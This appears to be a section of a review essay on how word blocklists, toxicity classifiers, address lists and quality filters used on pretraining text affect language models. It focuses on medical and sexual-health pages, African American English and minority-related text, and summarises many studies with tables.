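Losing medical web pages might matter little if models could learn almost all the same things from journals and textbooks. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of such pages in French. The team works at Doctolib, a company that needs models to pick out diseases, drugs and test results in clinical notes. They trained otherwise identical models on different medical corpora, for 20 billion tokens each, and compared them on seven tasks. Each model's score, from 0 to 100, is relative to the other models compared, so the scores exaggerate small differences.

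| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| PubMed research text translated into French | 38 |
| NACHOS, a curated French medical corpus | 46 |
| Medical web pages, without further selection | 45 |
| Web pages with at least 10% medical terms | 78 |
| Web pages with at least 10% medical terms and high educational quality | 81 |

The first three scores have standard errors of about 14 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. Ordinary medical web pages were about as useful as the curated corpus, and carefully selected ones were clearly better. Huang and colleagues credit the web's wider range of subjects and styles, from scientific papers to advice for patients. The team also collected more medical text from the web, 19.2 billion words compared with 1.3 billion in NACHOS.

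The measure that worked best on its own was the share of a page's characters that belong to medical terms. A gynecology page full of precise vocabulary scores higher on this measure than a chatty one, but is also more likely to contain "vulva". A word list that includes clinical terms may therefore delete some of the best training text about these parts of the body first.

The results may not carry over to chatbots, because these models were small, with 150 million parameters or fewer, and they classify or label text rather than write it. Huang and colleagues also compared corpora with one another and did not use a word list to remove pages. They also trained two final models, adding web pages rewritten by a language model to the training data, and tested them on Doctolib's own clinical notes. One scored 79.4 out of 100 and the other 78.5, compared with 79.0 for the best earlier French medical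 model.

### Can other sources replace the lost pages?

A developer whose filter removes medical web pages can add medical text from other sources. Rathi and Radford tested this while imitating an attacker who wanted to undo the filter. They trained their filtered models further on PubMed research articles until the models predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered ones did. Larger models needed less of this extra training relative to their original training.

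C4 also kept a lot of research: Dodge and colleagues found that three scientific publishers, PLOS, Frontiers and Springer, were among the 25 websites that contributed the most text to the filtered corpus. A model trained on C4 could therefore learn a lot of medicine from specialists, even if the filter deleted many of their articles on urology or gynecology. Archives such as PubMed can supply any deleted articles.

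Advice written for the public is harder to replace this way. A research article on emergency contraception may include a pill's failure rate but not how soon a teenager should take it. On the French study's public tests, the stronger of the two finished models did better on most tasks than an earlier model trained on translated PubMed text, but not at sorting research by medical specialty, the task closest to PubMed's content. Training on text from one kind of source seems to help most with tasks that involve similar text.

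A builder could also add public advice by collecting pages from health agencies, hospitals and rape crisis centers without applying the word list. This would take little work, but someone has to notice the gap first, and medical exam scores may not reveal it. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in three collections of exam questions, and left out pregnancy and public health. A model could do well on such exams and still give poor advice about contraception.

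## What changes in a model trained on blocklist-filtered text?

Training on text filtered with C4's word list makes a model less likely to produce toxic text and slightly worse at recognizing it. The study that showed this did not test the model on African American English (AAE) or sexual health, the areas where losses most concern the list's critics. Other ways of making models less toxic have made them worse at handling text by and about minorities, but those methods work differently from a word list.

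### Models trained with and without the list

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to find out how the choice of pretraining text affects a model. They trained one on C4 without the blocklist filter and with more duplicates removed, and another on the same text after filtering it with the LDNOOBW list. They did the same with the Pile, which combines web pages with books, research papers, court opinions, computer code and other sources. For comparison, they also filtered both corpora with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic. They tried several thresholds, each time removing the pages that scored above the threshold.

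They then tested two abilities:

- **Identifying toxic text.** They fine-tuned each model on labeled examples and tested it on new ones. The score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic text as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect model gets 100%.
- **Producing toxic text.** Without any fine-tuning, they had each model continue a prompt 25 times. The score is the share of prompts for which Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic. For a separate set of prompts about gender, race and religion, the score is the average share of continuations that were toxic.

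These are the results for C4:

| Test | Without the list | With the list | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying: Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 89.8 | −1.5% |
| Identifying: ToxiGen | 91.1 | 90.7 | −0.4% |
| Identifying: DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 87.0 | −2.2% |
| Identifying: DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 81.8 | −2.9% |
| Producing: toxic prompts | 84.6 | 74.7 | −11.7% |
| Producing: harmless prompts | 41.8 | 31.8 | −23.9% |
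| Producing: prompts about gender, race or religion | 3.9 | 2.3 | −41.0% |

The paper's summary scores of −1.8 for identifying toxic text and −25.6 for producing it match the averages of these relative changes. The largest relative change, −41%, is a fall of only 1.6 percentage points. The filtered model still produced at least one toxic continuation for three quarters of the toxic prompts, and the score of −25.6 does not mean that a quarter of the toxic output disappeared.

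The next table compares the list with Perspective on both corpora, using the summary scores.

| Corpus and filter | Text kept | Identifying toxic text | Producing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, word list | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 |
| C4, Perspective at 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| C4, Perspective at 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| C4, Perspective at 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Pile, word list | 70.7% | −1.6 | −28.0 |
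| Pile, Perspective at 0.7 | 90.8% | −1.0 | −18.1 |
| Pile, Perspective at 0.5 | 80.7% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| Pile, Perspective at 0.3 | 60.1% | −2.7 | −31.1 |

The list removed 21.4% of C4 by this count. In their audit, Dodge and colleagues found that it removed 21% of tokens but only 7.3% of pages, so the column probably measures the amount of text rather than the number of pages.

On C4, filtering with Perspective reduced toxic output more than the blocklist did, relative to the amount of text removed. Based on results at the two nearest thresholds, a Perspective filter that kept as much text as the blocklist would have lowered the toxicity score by about 32%, compared with 26% for the blocklist. On the Pile, the same calculation gives nearly equal reductions, about 29% for Perspective and 28% for the blocklist.

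### How reliable these results are

The comparison may favor Perspective, because it also graded the models' output. If Perspective scores some kind of abuse as harmless, its filter leaves that abuse in the corpus, the model learns to write it, and Perspective scores it as harmless again in the output. The tests of how well the models identify toxic text don't have this problem, because their labels come from other sources.

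Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the changes could be due to chance differences between training runs. The paper also gives two different sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4, without explaining why. On Social Bias Frames, for example, the model scored 91.2 in one set and 93.1 in the other, a bigger difference than the word list made. With the second set as the baseline, the list's summary scores would be about −1.6 and −22.5. The averages are therefore fairly reliable, but the results of single tests are not. On round 3 of DynaHate, for example, the loss would shrink from 2.0 points to 0.4.

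Filtering appears to make models worse at identifying toxic text, though the size of the effect is less certain. Longpre and colleagues trained 12 models on text filtered with the word list or with Perspective, and all 12 did worse on average than the model trained on the same corpus without filtering. Performance fell further as the Perspective filter became stricter.

Fine-tuning may have hidden part of the loss. Each model was trained on labeled examples of toxic text before the test, which could make up for some of what it had missed in pretraining. A model that has to recognize abuse without this fine-tuning might lose more. Longpre and colleagues suspect that their findings also apply to models used without fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

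### Effects on general ability

Longpre and colleagues also tested whether filtering C4 affected how well the models answered questions unrelated to toxicity. They fine-tuned the models on one collection of questions and tested them on many others. They report these results for Perspective but not for the word list.

| Perspective threshold | Text kept | Biomedical questions | Web questions | All questions |
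|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −3.0 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −2.9 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −3.3 | −2.4 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.5 | −4.4 | −2.7 |

If the list has the same effect as a Perspective filter that removes the same amount of text, it would lower the overall score by 1.2 to 2.0. This is only a guess, because the list and the filter delete different pages.

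The biomedical column is weak evidence that filters damage medical knowledge. Three of its four question sets consist mainly of school science, and none is about sexual health. The loss also doesn't grow with the amount of text removed. Removing 5% lowered the score by 3.0, while removing 39% lowered it by 2.5. Chance is a simpler explanation for this than the possibility that the most toxic 5% of pages held nearly everything that mattered for these questions.

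Longpre and colleagues note that the filtered models may have done worse just because they had less text to learn from. But when the researchers removed the 8% of C4 with the *lowest* toxicity scores, the average score for answering questions rose by 1.7. Removing the 9% that looked least like Wikipedia and books raised it by 2.5. Every model also trained for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens, so a model with a smaller corpus repeated some text. The pages with high toxicity scores may have been unusually useful. In C4 they were 2.5 times as long as average, and a quality filter rated them above pages with low toxicity scores.

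An older experiment seems to point the other way. When Raffel and colleagues introduced C4, they compared a model trained on it with one trained on an unfiltered version, using models of about 220 million parameters. The filtered text gave better results on every task:

| Task | C4 | Unfiltered C4 |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE (language understanding) | 83.3 | 81.5 |
| SuperGLUE (harder language understanding) | 71.4 | 68.0 |
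| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 80.9 | 78.8 |
| Summarizing news | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| Translating English to German | 27.0 | 26.6 |
| Translating English to French | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| Translating English to Romanian | 27.7 | 27.2 |

This result does not show that the word list helped, because the unfiltered version also dropped every other cleaning rule except language detection. Those rules deleted far more text than the list did and could have produced the whole improvement even if the list did some harm. Raffel and colleagues did not report results for a model trained with every rule except the word list.

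The paper's other comparisons do support one claim in the case against blocklists, that models perform worse on kinds of text they have rarely seen. A model trained only on C4's news pages scored 73.7 on a reading test based on news articles, against 68.2 for the model trained on all of C4. A model trained on Wikipedia and ebooks scored 50.9 on a reading test that draws heavily on fiction, against 25.8 for C4. Switching from C4 to either of these corpora changes the training text much more than removing the blocklist does, so the blocklist's effects are probably smaller.

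### Measuring how well a model handles a kind of text

None of the tests so far shows whether filtering makes a model worse at AAE, or at text about gay people. Researchers usually measure this with perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts real text. The model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then

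loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/20, its loss is about 3.0 and its perplexity is 20, the same as for a random pick among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so adding 0.7 to the loss roughly doubles the perplexity.

Some kinds of text, such as tweets, are harder for any model to predict than others, such as encyclopedia articles. A higher perplexity on AAE therefore doesn't prove that a filter caused the difference. It is more informative to compare how much filtering the training data changes the perplexity on each kind of text.

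### Making a finished model less toxic

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, made this comparison with GPT-2 medium, a model that OpenAI had released in 2019. They did not filter its pretraining text. Instead, they applied four methods to the finished model:

- DAPT trains the model further on harmless text.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state while it writes.
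- GeDi combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained to avoid toxic text.
- Output filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

The researchers measured perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English, on White-aligned English versions of the same tweets, and on 1,000 harmless tweets that mention a minority identity with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied the perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets mentioning identities. Part of the increase probably occurred because the methods were trained on online comments and tested on tweets, but that would not explain why the increase was so uneven.

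Stronger settings widened the gap. Before any treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English. At the strongest GeDi setting in the comparison, it was almost 400 times as high. Few developers would use a model damaged that badly, so the figure is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size.

Xu and colleagues also had people compare the treated models' writing with the original's, using the first halves of 50 AAE tweets and 50 White-aligned tweets as prompts. All four methods made the output less toxic, but they reduced its quality more after AAE prompts, especially how well it stayed on topic. On that measure, raters preferred GeDi half as often after AAE prompts as after White-aligned ones.

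Xu and colleagues blame the labeled comments that all four methods learned from. People who don't know AAE often label it as toxic, and many truly toxic comments name the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on such labels can learn to treat AAE, or the word "gay", as a sign of toxicity. The methods then steer the language model away from both.

A word list can't make this kind of error because it isn't trained on labels, and Shutterstock's list does not contain "gay". A list used to filter training text also doesn't guide the model's output during generation. Any harm would come from training the model on less AAE and less text about gay people. The 400-fold gap is therefore a poor guide to a blocklist's effects.

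### Filtering the training text with a classifier

An experiment at DeepMind comes closer to a blocklist, because it filtered the text before pretraining. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4. One used the whole corpus, and the others used only pages with Perspective scores of at most 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, thresholds that kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages. These thresholds are very strict, since even 0.2 removes many pages that Perspective rates as probably harmless.

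The filtered models became worse at predicting text in general, and much worse at predicting toxic text. The table gives the loss on C4 pages kept out of training.

| Training text | Loss on the least toxic pages | Loss on the most toxic pages |
|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Perspective score up to 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Perspective score up to 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

In terms of perplexity, the mildest filter made the least toxic pages about 3% harder for the model to predict and the most toxic pages about 72% harder. A filter can therefore make a model much worse at predicting one kind of text while barely changing its average performance. Filtering with a word list could have the same effect on a model's predictions of sexual-health pages.

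Welbl and colleagues found smaller differences of the same kind in text about people. The model trained on all of C4 predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training text raised the loss more for actresses than for male actors, and more for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. Text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering, but its loss rose the most.

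They found the same pattern for dialect in tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' model rated at least 80% likely to be African American English (AAE) or White-aligned English. Even without the extra filter, the language model's loss was 5.53 on AAE and 4.77 on White-aligned English, so its perplexity was about twice as high on AAE. Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on AAE.

All of these models, including the unfiltered one, learned from text that had already passed C4's word list. The experiment can therefore show what a strict classifier adds to the list's effects, but not the effects of the list itself. Welbl and colleagues do warn in a footnote that the list's mistakes may affect what the resulting models can handle.

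Welbl and colleagues also warn against relying on the loss alone, because a serious bias may barely raise it. Suppose a program screens a model's output and rejects anything that mentions an actress. They prove that if the program accepts at least a share *a* of the output, it can raise the loss on a text of *n* tokens by at most −ln(*a*)/*n*. If *a* is 1% and *n* is 100, the increase is less than 0.05, even though the system will never write about an actress. The proof covers screening of output rather than training text, but they consider the concern relevant to both.

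Their human ratings help in judging the results of Longpre and colleagues, who relied on Perspective alone. Filtering the training text made the output less toxic according to both Perspective and the human raters. But after the strongest treatments, most outputs that Perspective still rated as very likely toxic were harmless according to the human raters. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the flagged outputs from the most heavily filtered model. So Perspective probably detects a real drop in toxicity after filtering but overstates how much is left.

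### Whether a model benefits from offensive text

Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers use pretraining to teach a model to recognize toxic text, and later training to stop it from writing any. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested a version of this idea. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training text. For each mixture, they trained two models from different random starting points.

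As expected, models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more toxic text. But they were also better at identifying toxicity, and several methods of reducing toxicity worked better on them. The table shows the toxicity of the models' continuations of one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
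| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues argue that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, mixed up with unrelated ideas, so suppressing it disturbs other abilities. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly more accurately from the internal activity of models trained on 4chan. Weak steering made the model trained with 10% 4chan text much less toxic than the C4 model and hardly affected its ability to predict ordinary text. With more than 10% 4chan text, the benefit of steering shrank.

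The paper also reports that the 10% model was harder to trick into giving harmful answers than the C4 model. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 10% model and 46% on the C4 model. The test used 200 attack prompts, so a difference of this size could easily be chance.

These results weaken the case for removing offensive text before training, since a developer may be able to get a less toxic model by keeping some of it. They provide little evidence about mistaken deletions, because Li and colleagues added abusive forum posts rather than restoring the pages that the word list had removed from C4. The models were also small, and Perspective again scored the output.

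### Other reasons why models do worse on AAE

Even if a model trained on C4 handles AAE badly, the word list may not be the main reason. AAE was rare before the list was applied, and removing the list would give C4 only about 1.6 times as many AAE pages, which is about two thirds of a doubling. Suppose the loss on AAE falls by a fixed amount each time the quantity of AAE in the corpus doubles. To close the whole gap of 0.76 that Welbl and colleagues measured, each doubling would have to lower the loss by 1.1, which would cut the perplexity to a third. An effect that large is unlikely, although the list could still account for a small part of the gap.

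Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for differences at each stage of a modern language model's operation and training. The study used pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in Standard American English, and found several:

- **Splitting text into tokens.** The programs that do this used about 0.07 more tokens per word for AAE, partly because they tend to break up unfamiliar spellings.
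- **Predicting text.** Nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families all predicted AAE less well. The average difference in loss was about 0.56, which makes the perplexity about 1.75 times as high.
- **Learning from text.** Elle calculated how each model's parameters would change if it trained on a given text. The changes for two versions of the same problem, one in each dialect, were less alike than those for two unrelated problems in Standard American English.
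- **Rewarding answers.** Developers use reward models to score answers during later training. Most of those tested preferred one dialect to the other, but the preference depended on the task. They leaned toward Standard American English for algorithm problems and toward AAE for logic and planning.
- **Solving problems.** Accuracy was 3.09 percentage points lower when a problem was written in AAE. Random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.23 points.

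Elle also tested whether the way models split words explains the rest. Nine models read the same problems one character at a time, so that both dialects were split the same way. The difference in accuracy grew for five models and shrank for four, so changing how a trained model splits words does not remove the difference.

Elle's evidence shows that differences are present at every stage, but not that the disadvantage builds up at each one, as Elle concludes. A shortage of AAE in the pretraining corpus could produce several of these differences at once, since a model will find an unfamiliar dialect harder to predict and to reason in. Elle did not train any models or compare data filters, and acknowledges that the experiments cannot show when the differences arise, so the study doesn't rule out filtering as a cause. Its results do make it unlikely that dropping a word list alone would make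 models treat the two dialects equally.

### What remains untested

None of these studies trained models with and without the LDNOOBW list and then compared them on AAE, text about gay people or questions about sexual health. Longpre and colleagues trained suitable models but reported only their results on toxicity tests. Rathi and Radford's experiment with medical text did not use a word list.

The studies also don't separate a filter's mistakes from its intended deletions, and both could have contributed to the changes that Longpre and colleagues measured. Measuring the effect of the mistakes alone would require training another model on the filtered corpus plus the harmless pages that the list had removed.

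It is also unclear whether the effects would persist in the much larger models now in use, which go through far more training after pretraining. The extra training might fill some of the gaps, but a separate experiment by Longpre and colleagues suggests that this can't be assumed. They pretrained models on web text from different years, then fine-tuned them on examples from the same year as the test. Models pretrained on text from a different year than the test still did worse, and performance dropped more for models of 1.5 billion parameters than for models of 20 million.

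## What has replaced the word list, and does it remove less by mistake?

Developers now also filter web text with lists of site addresses, toxicity classifiers and quality filters, though many still use a word list too. Address lists probably delete fewer medical and legal pages by mistake than C4's rule did. Toxicity classifiers usually delete less text than the word list, but they tend to misjudge African American English (AAE). Quality filters delete much more text and favor some subjects and writers over others. The design with the best evidence for reducing mistakes keeps the word list but lets a classifier override it.

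### What developers report

Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports, mostly on models that ranked high on public leaderboards. They sorted the ways of keeping harmful text out of training data into eight kinds.

| Method | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Trains only on trusted collections, such as Wikipedia | BERT |
| Document seeding | Selects pages by a simple rule, such as upvotes on Reddit | MPT-7B |
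| Quality filter | Keeps pages that resemble good examples | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that a trained model rates as harmful | OLMo |
| Rules | Removes text that matches a word list or other fixed rule | T5 |
| Address blocklist | Removes pages from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | Has people choose websites or label examples | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Applies its own policy, usually without giving details | Gemini |

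The survey also found that developers have become less open about their filters. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, it found no description of such filtering. Google's report on Gemma mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content, but doesn't identify them. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus from AllenAI, similarly concludes from its review of other developers' disclosures that "we know next to nothing about the pretraining data used for Claude". The survey's newest reports date from 2024, so it doesn't cover today's leading models.

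DeepMind filtered the web text for its Gopher model with SafeSearch, Google's detector of explicit web pages, instead of a word list. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) explains that word lists had been found to remove inoffensive content associated with minority groups, citing the audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues. But C4 was also one of Gopher's sources, so its blocklist still affected part of the training text unless DeepMind used the version without it. SafeSearch is also Google's own system, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether it makes fewer mistakes than a word list.

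Meta did no additional filtering of Llama 2's datasets for toxicity. *Llama 2* (2023) gives three reasons: the model would be more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, it would need fewer examples in later safety training, and Meta would avoid the "accidental demographic erasure" that too much cleaning can cause.

Meta resumed filtering a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes removing websites known for adult content, then counting "dirty words" to find adult sites that the address lists had missed. Stranisci and Hardmeier classify Llama 3 under "safety policy", so their table understates how many developers still use word lists.

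Other reports show that word lists remain common. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) counts address lists and keyword matching among the most widely adopted methods, but warns that they may exclude a lot of data by accident. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a list of 36,289 words for the Chinese model InternLM2, about 90 times as many entries as Shutterstock's English list.

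### Blocking websites instead of words

RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models, shows how filtering by address works. Its builders decided against a word list because C4's had removed legal and medical pages, and against toxicity classifiers because those can remove too much text from minorities. According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), they looked for adult content only in a page's web address, in two ways:

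- **A list of websites.** They blocked about 4.6 million sites, using a public list originally meant for universities. Almost 99% of the entries are adult sites. Only 390 are in the category for hate and racism.
- **Words in the address.** An unmistakable string such as "groupsex" blocks an address even as part of a longer word. Words such as "porn" count only as whole words, and milder ones such as "sex" and "escort" block an address only if at least two appear.

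With this method, a clinic's site can use the word "vagina" without being removed, provided that its address doesn't look pornographic. However, one wrong entry in the list can remove thousands of pages. When the builders tried the list on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. They then inspected every site with more than 4,000 matching pages and found that fewer than 100 had been listed by mistake, including popular blogging platforms and pop culture news sites. These sites accounted for a significant share of the removed pages.

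The builders took these sites off the list. Large mistakes of this kind are easy to find, because someone can sort the sites by page count and start at the top. A support group with 50 pages would not be caught this way and would stay blocked.

C4's word list removed 7.3% of pages, ten times the share that matched RefinedWeb's list of sites. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because C4's other rules had already removed most pages before the word list ran, but the difference is large. RefinedWeb's address filter also ignores the words on the page, and matching those words caused C4's mistakes with medical and legal text. Giving up the word list didn't obviously hurt performance. In tests of models with a billion parameters, those trained on RefinedWeb averaged 56.2% and those trained on C4 averaged 55.7%, though the corpora differ in many other ways.

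An address filter misses offensive pages on ordinary sites, such as a pornographic story on a blogging platform. It also does little about racism, because it has so few entries for hate. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that corpora filtered by address or by bad words still contain toxic text. It proposes rewriting harmful text and adding context, so that a model can still learn about the subject.

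### Requiring more than one match

A builder can also keep the word list but delete a page only if it contains several listed words. *WebCode2M* (2024), which describes a collection of web pages for training models to write code, explains that an ordinary page may contain a few inappropriate words, while an adult site usually contains far more. The collection's builders tried several thresholds on a first batch of pages and reviewed the results by hand.

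The benefit of requiring two matches before removing a page, instead of one, depends on the page. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is on the list and that listed words occur independently. A page of 10,000 words then has a 63% chance of containing at least one listed word, but only a 26% chance of containing two or more. Requiring two matches would therefore keep many long pages on unrelated subjects.

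Counting listed words spares pages with a single stray one, but it would do much less for sexual health, because a page on contraception needs listed words throughout. If one word in 100 is on the list, a 400-word page has a 98% chance of containing at least one listed word and a 91% chance of containing two or more. A higher threshold would keep more of these pages, but also more pornography.

Some dataset builders still remove a whole document after one match. *mOSCAR* (2024), a paper on a multilingual collection of text and images, describes doing this with an English search pattern for adult content. The pattern removed only about 0.5% of documents, mostly English ones, so what is on the list matters more than how strict the rule is.

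### Toxicity classifiers

Unlike a word list, a toxicity classifier can use the surrounding words, so it could in principle learn that "butt" is harmless after "cigarette". In the test with famous names, all three toxicity classifiers removed much less text than the LDNOOBW list.

But classifiers differ in what they flag as harmful, so they can't all be right. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and the FastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. A low removal rate may mean that a classifier misses a lot of harmful text.

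Classifiers also learn the judgments of the people who labeled their examples, which may explain the bias against AAE that Sap and colleagues found. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites later research in which Perspective's ratings resembled those of conservative white women, who tended to see AAE as more toxic.

A classifier can delete fewer pages in African American English than C4's list did and still treat the dialect unfairly. Few developers check for this. Stranisci and Hardmeier name the Dolma team as a notable exception because it tested its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

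#### Discussing harm and promoting it

Filters delete many pages by mistake because they can't tell a page that discusses a harmful subject from one that promotes it. To make this distinction, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) classifies pages as safe, topical or toxic. Topical pages discuss a harmful subject without promoting harm. In the sexual category, they include clinical information, art with nudity, and education about consent.

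The researchers tested Perspective and a detailed set of instructions for GPT-4o on 491 web pages that two experts had labeled. Running GPT-4o on billions of pages would be expensive, so they also used its labels to train a much smaller model, HarmFormer. The table shows how well each system identified toxic text, including in a public collection of short texts from OpenAI.

| System | Precision, web pages | Recall, web pages | Precision, short texts | Recall, short texts |
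|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 80% | 51% | 82% | 55% |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 87% | 79% | 72% | 91% |
| HarmFormer | 88% | 81% | 64% | 84% |

HarmFormer's results on web pages come from a different test set and measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. On the short texts, which had independent labels, its precision was 64%, so about a third of what it flagged was harmless. On web pages, most of its false positives were pages that reported hateful statements without endorsing them. C4's word list also wrongly removes newspaper articles that quote a slur.

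These results don't show how much better the classifiers are than a word list, because Mendu and colleagues didn't test a word list on the same pages. The precision figures also may not hold for the web as a whole, because they chose the 491 pages to cover every kind of harm, which made toxic pages and difficult topical pages much more common in the sample than on the web.

Long pages are also a problem for classifiers. Many can process only a short passage at a time, so Mendu and colleagues cut each page into pieces of 500 characters for Perspective and used the highest score. As with a word list, one bad result is then enough to flag the whole page. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless pages that are 20 pieces long.

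#### Signs of missing pages in C4

Mendu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label a million pages from each of three sources. The table shows the share of pages in each group.

| Source | Toxic, sexual | Topical, sexual | Toxic, all subjects | Topical, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2.2% | 0.5% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

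Topical pages are twice as common in C4 as in unfiltered Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues point out that cleaning removes many shopping pages, which leaves a higher proportion of news, health and law. But the share of topical pages about sex did not rise, while the combined share for the other four harmful subjects more than doubled, from 2.9% to 6.3%. If the share about sex had grown at the same rate, it would be about 1.1% of C4 instead of 0.5%.

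This suggests that C4 lost roughly half of its harmless pages about sex, and the word list is the most likely cause. The estimate is very rough, because it depends on GPT-4o's labels, rounded percentages and crawls from different times.

FineWeb has nearly three times C4's share of topical pages about sex, and nearly twice its share of toxic ones. That would make sense if FineWeb's builders had not used the word list. Mendu and colleagues write that the builders did use it, but *From Data to Device* says FineWeb used a blocklist of web addresses and doesn't mention a word list.

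### Quality filters

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says that trained models are a popular way to filter text for quality, and that quality filtering makes language models safer, improves their performance and lowers the cost of training them.

Quality filters are nevertheless poor at finding harmful text. Like the OpenWebText filter, the Wikipedia filter that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested kept a larger share of the sentences flagged as harmful (at least 90%) than of all sentences (85%). Removing the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the harmful ones.

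#### Which writing counts as good

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3 to find out which kinds of text such filters score highly. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl. The classifier gives each text a probability of being "high quality". They then ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools.

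Opinion articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

Articles also scored higher if the school was in a wealthier, better educated or more urban area. Each effect was small. Schools in entirely urban counties scored about 7 points higher on average than those in entirely rural ones, and a doubling of local home values added 1 point. School and neighborhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The study measured scores rather than deletions, and teenage journalism may not represent the rest of the web.

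The filter's quality scores did not match other standards of quality very well. News from unreliable outlets scored about as high as news from reliable ones. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer Prize-winning nonfiction, and lower than amateur fan fiction.

#### Which websites the filters remove

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English, on a much wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where people or organizations describe themselves. From these pages they extracted each site's subject, its location and, for individuals, their occupation. They then ran the filters on another page from each site.

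One of the six, Gopher's set of rules, deletes pages that are too short or repetitive, contain too many symbols, or lack common words such as "the" and "of". It removed 26% of pages by individuals and 28% of those by organizations, but the rates varied much more by subject and occupation.

| Grouped by | Least removed | Most removed |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Law (19%) | Women's fashion (47%) |
| Occupation or role | Counselors (16%) | Jewelry designers (42%) |
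| Region | Northern Europe (26%) | Eastern Asia (31%) |

The other five quality filters were trained models. Lucy and colleagues set each to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors' pages. A filter trained to prefer Wikipedia removed about 20% of pages by dental assistants and by people who called themselves "momma". Pages linked to less prestigious occupations generally scored lower, though the relationship was weak.

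Language detectors also removed English pages unevenly. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages repeated their content in another language, while others were in English but contained foreign names that caused the detector to misclassify them.

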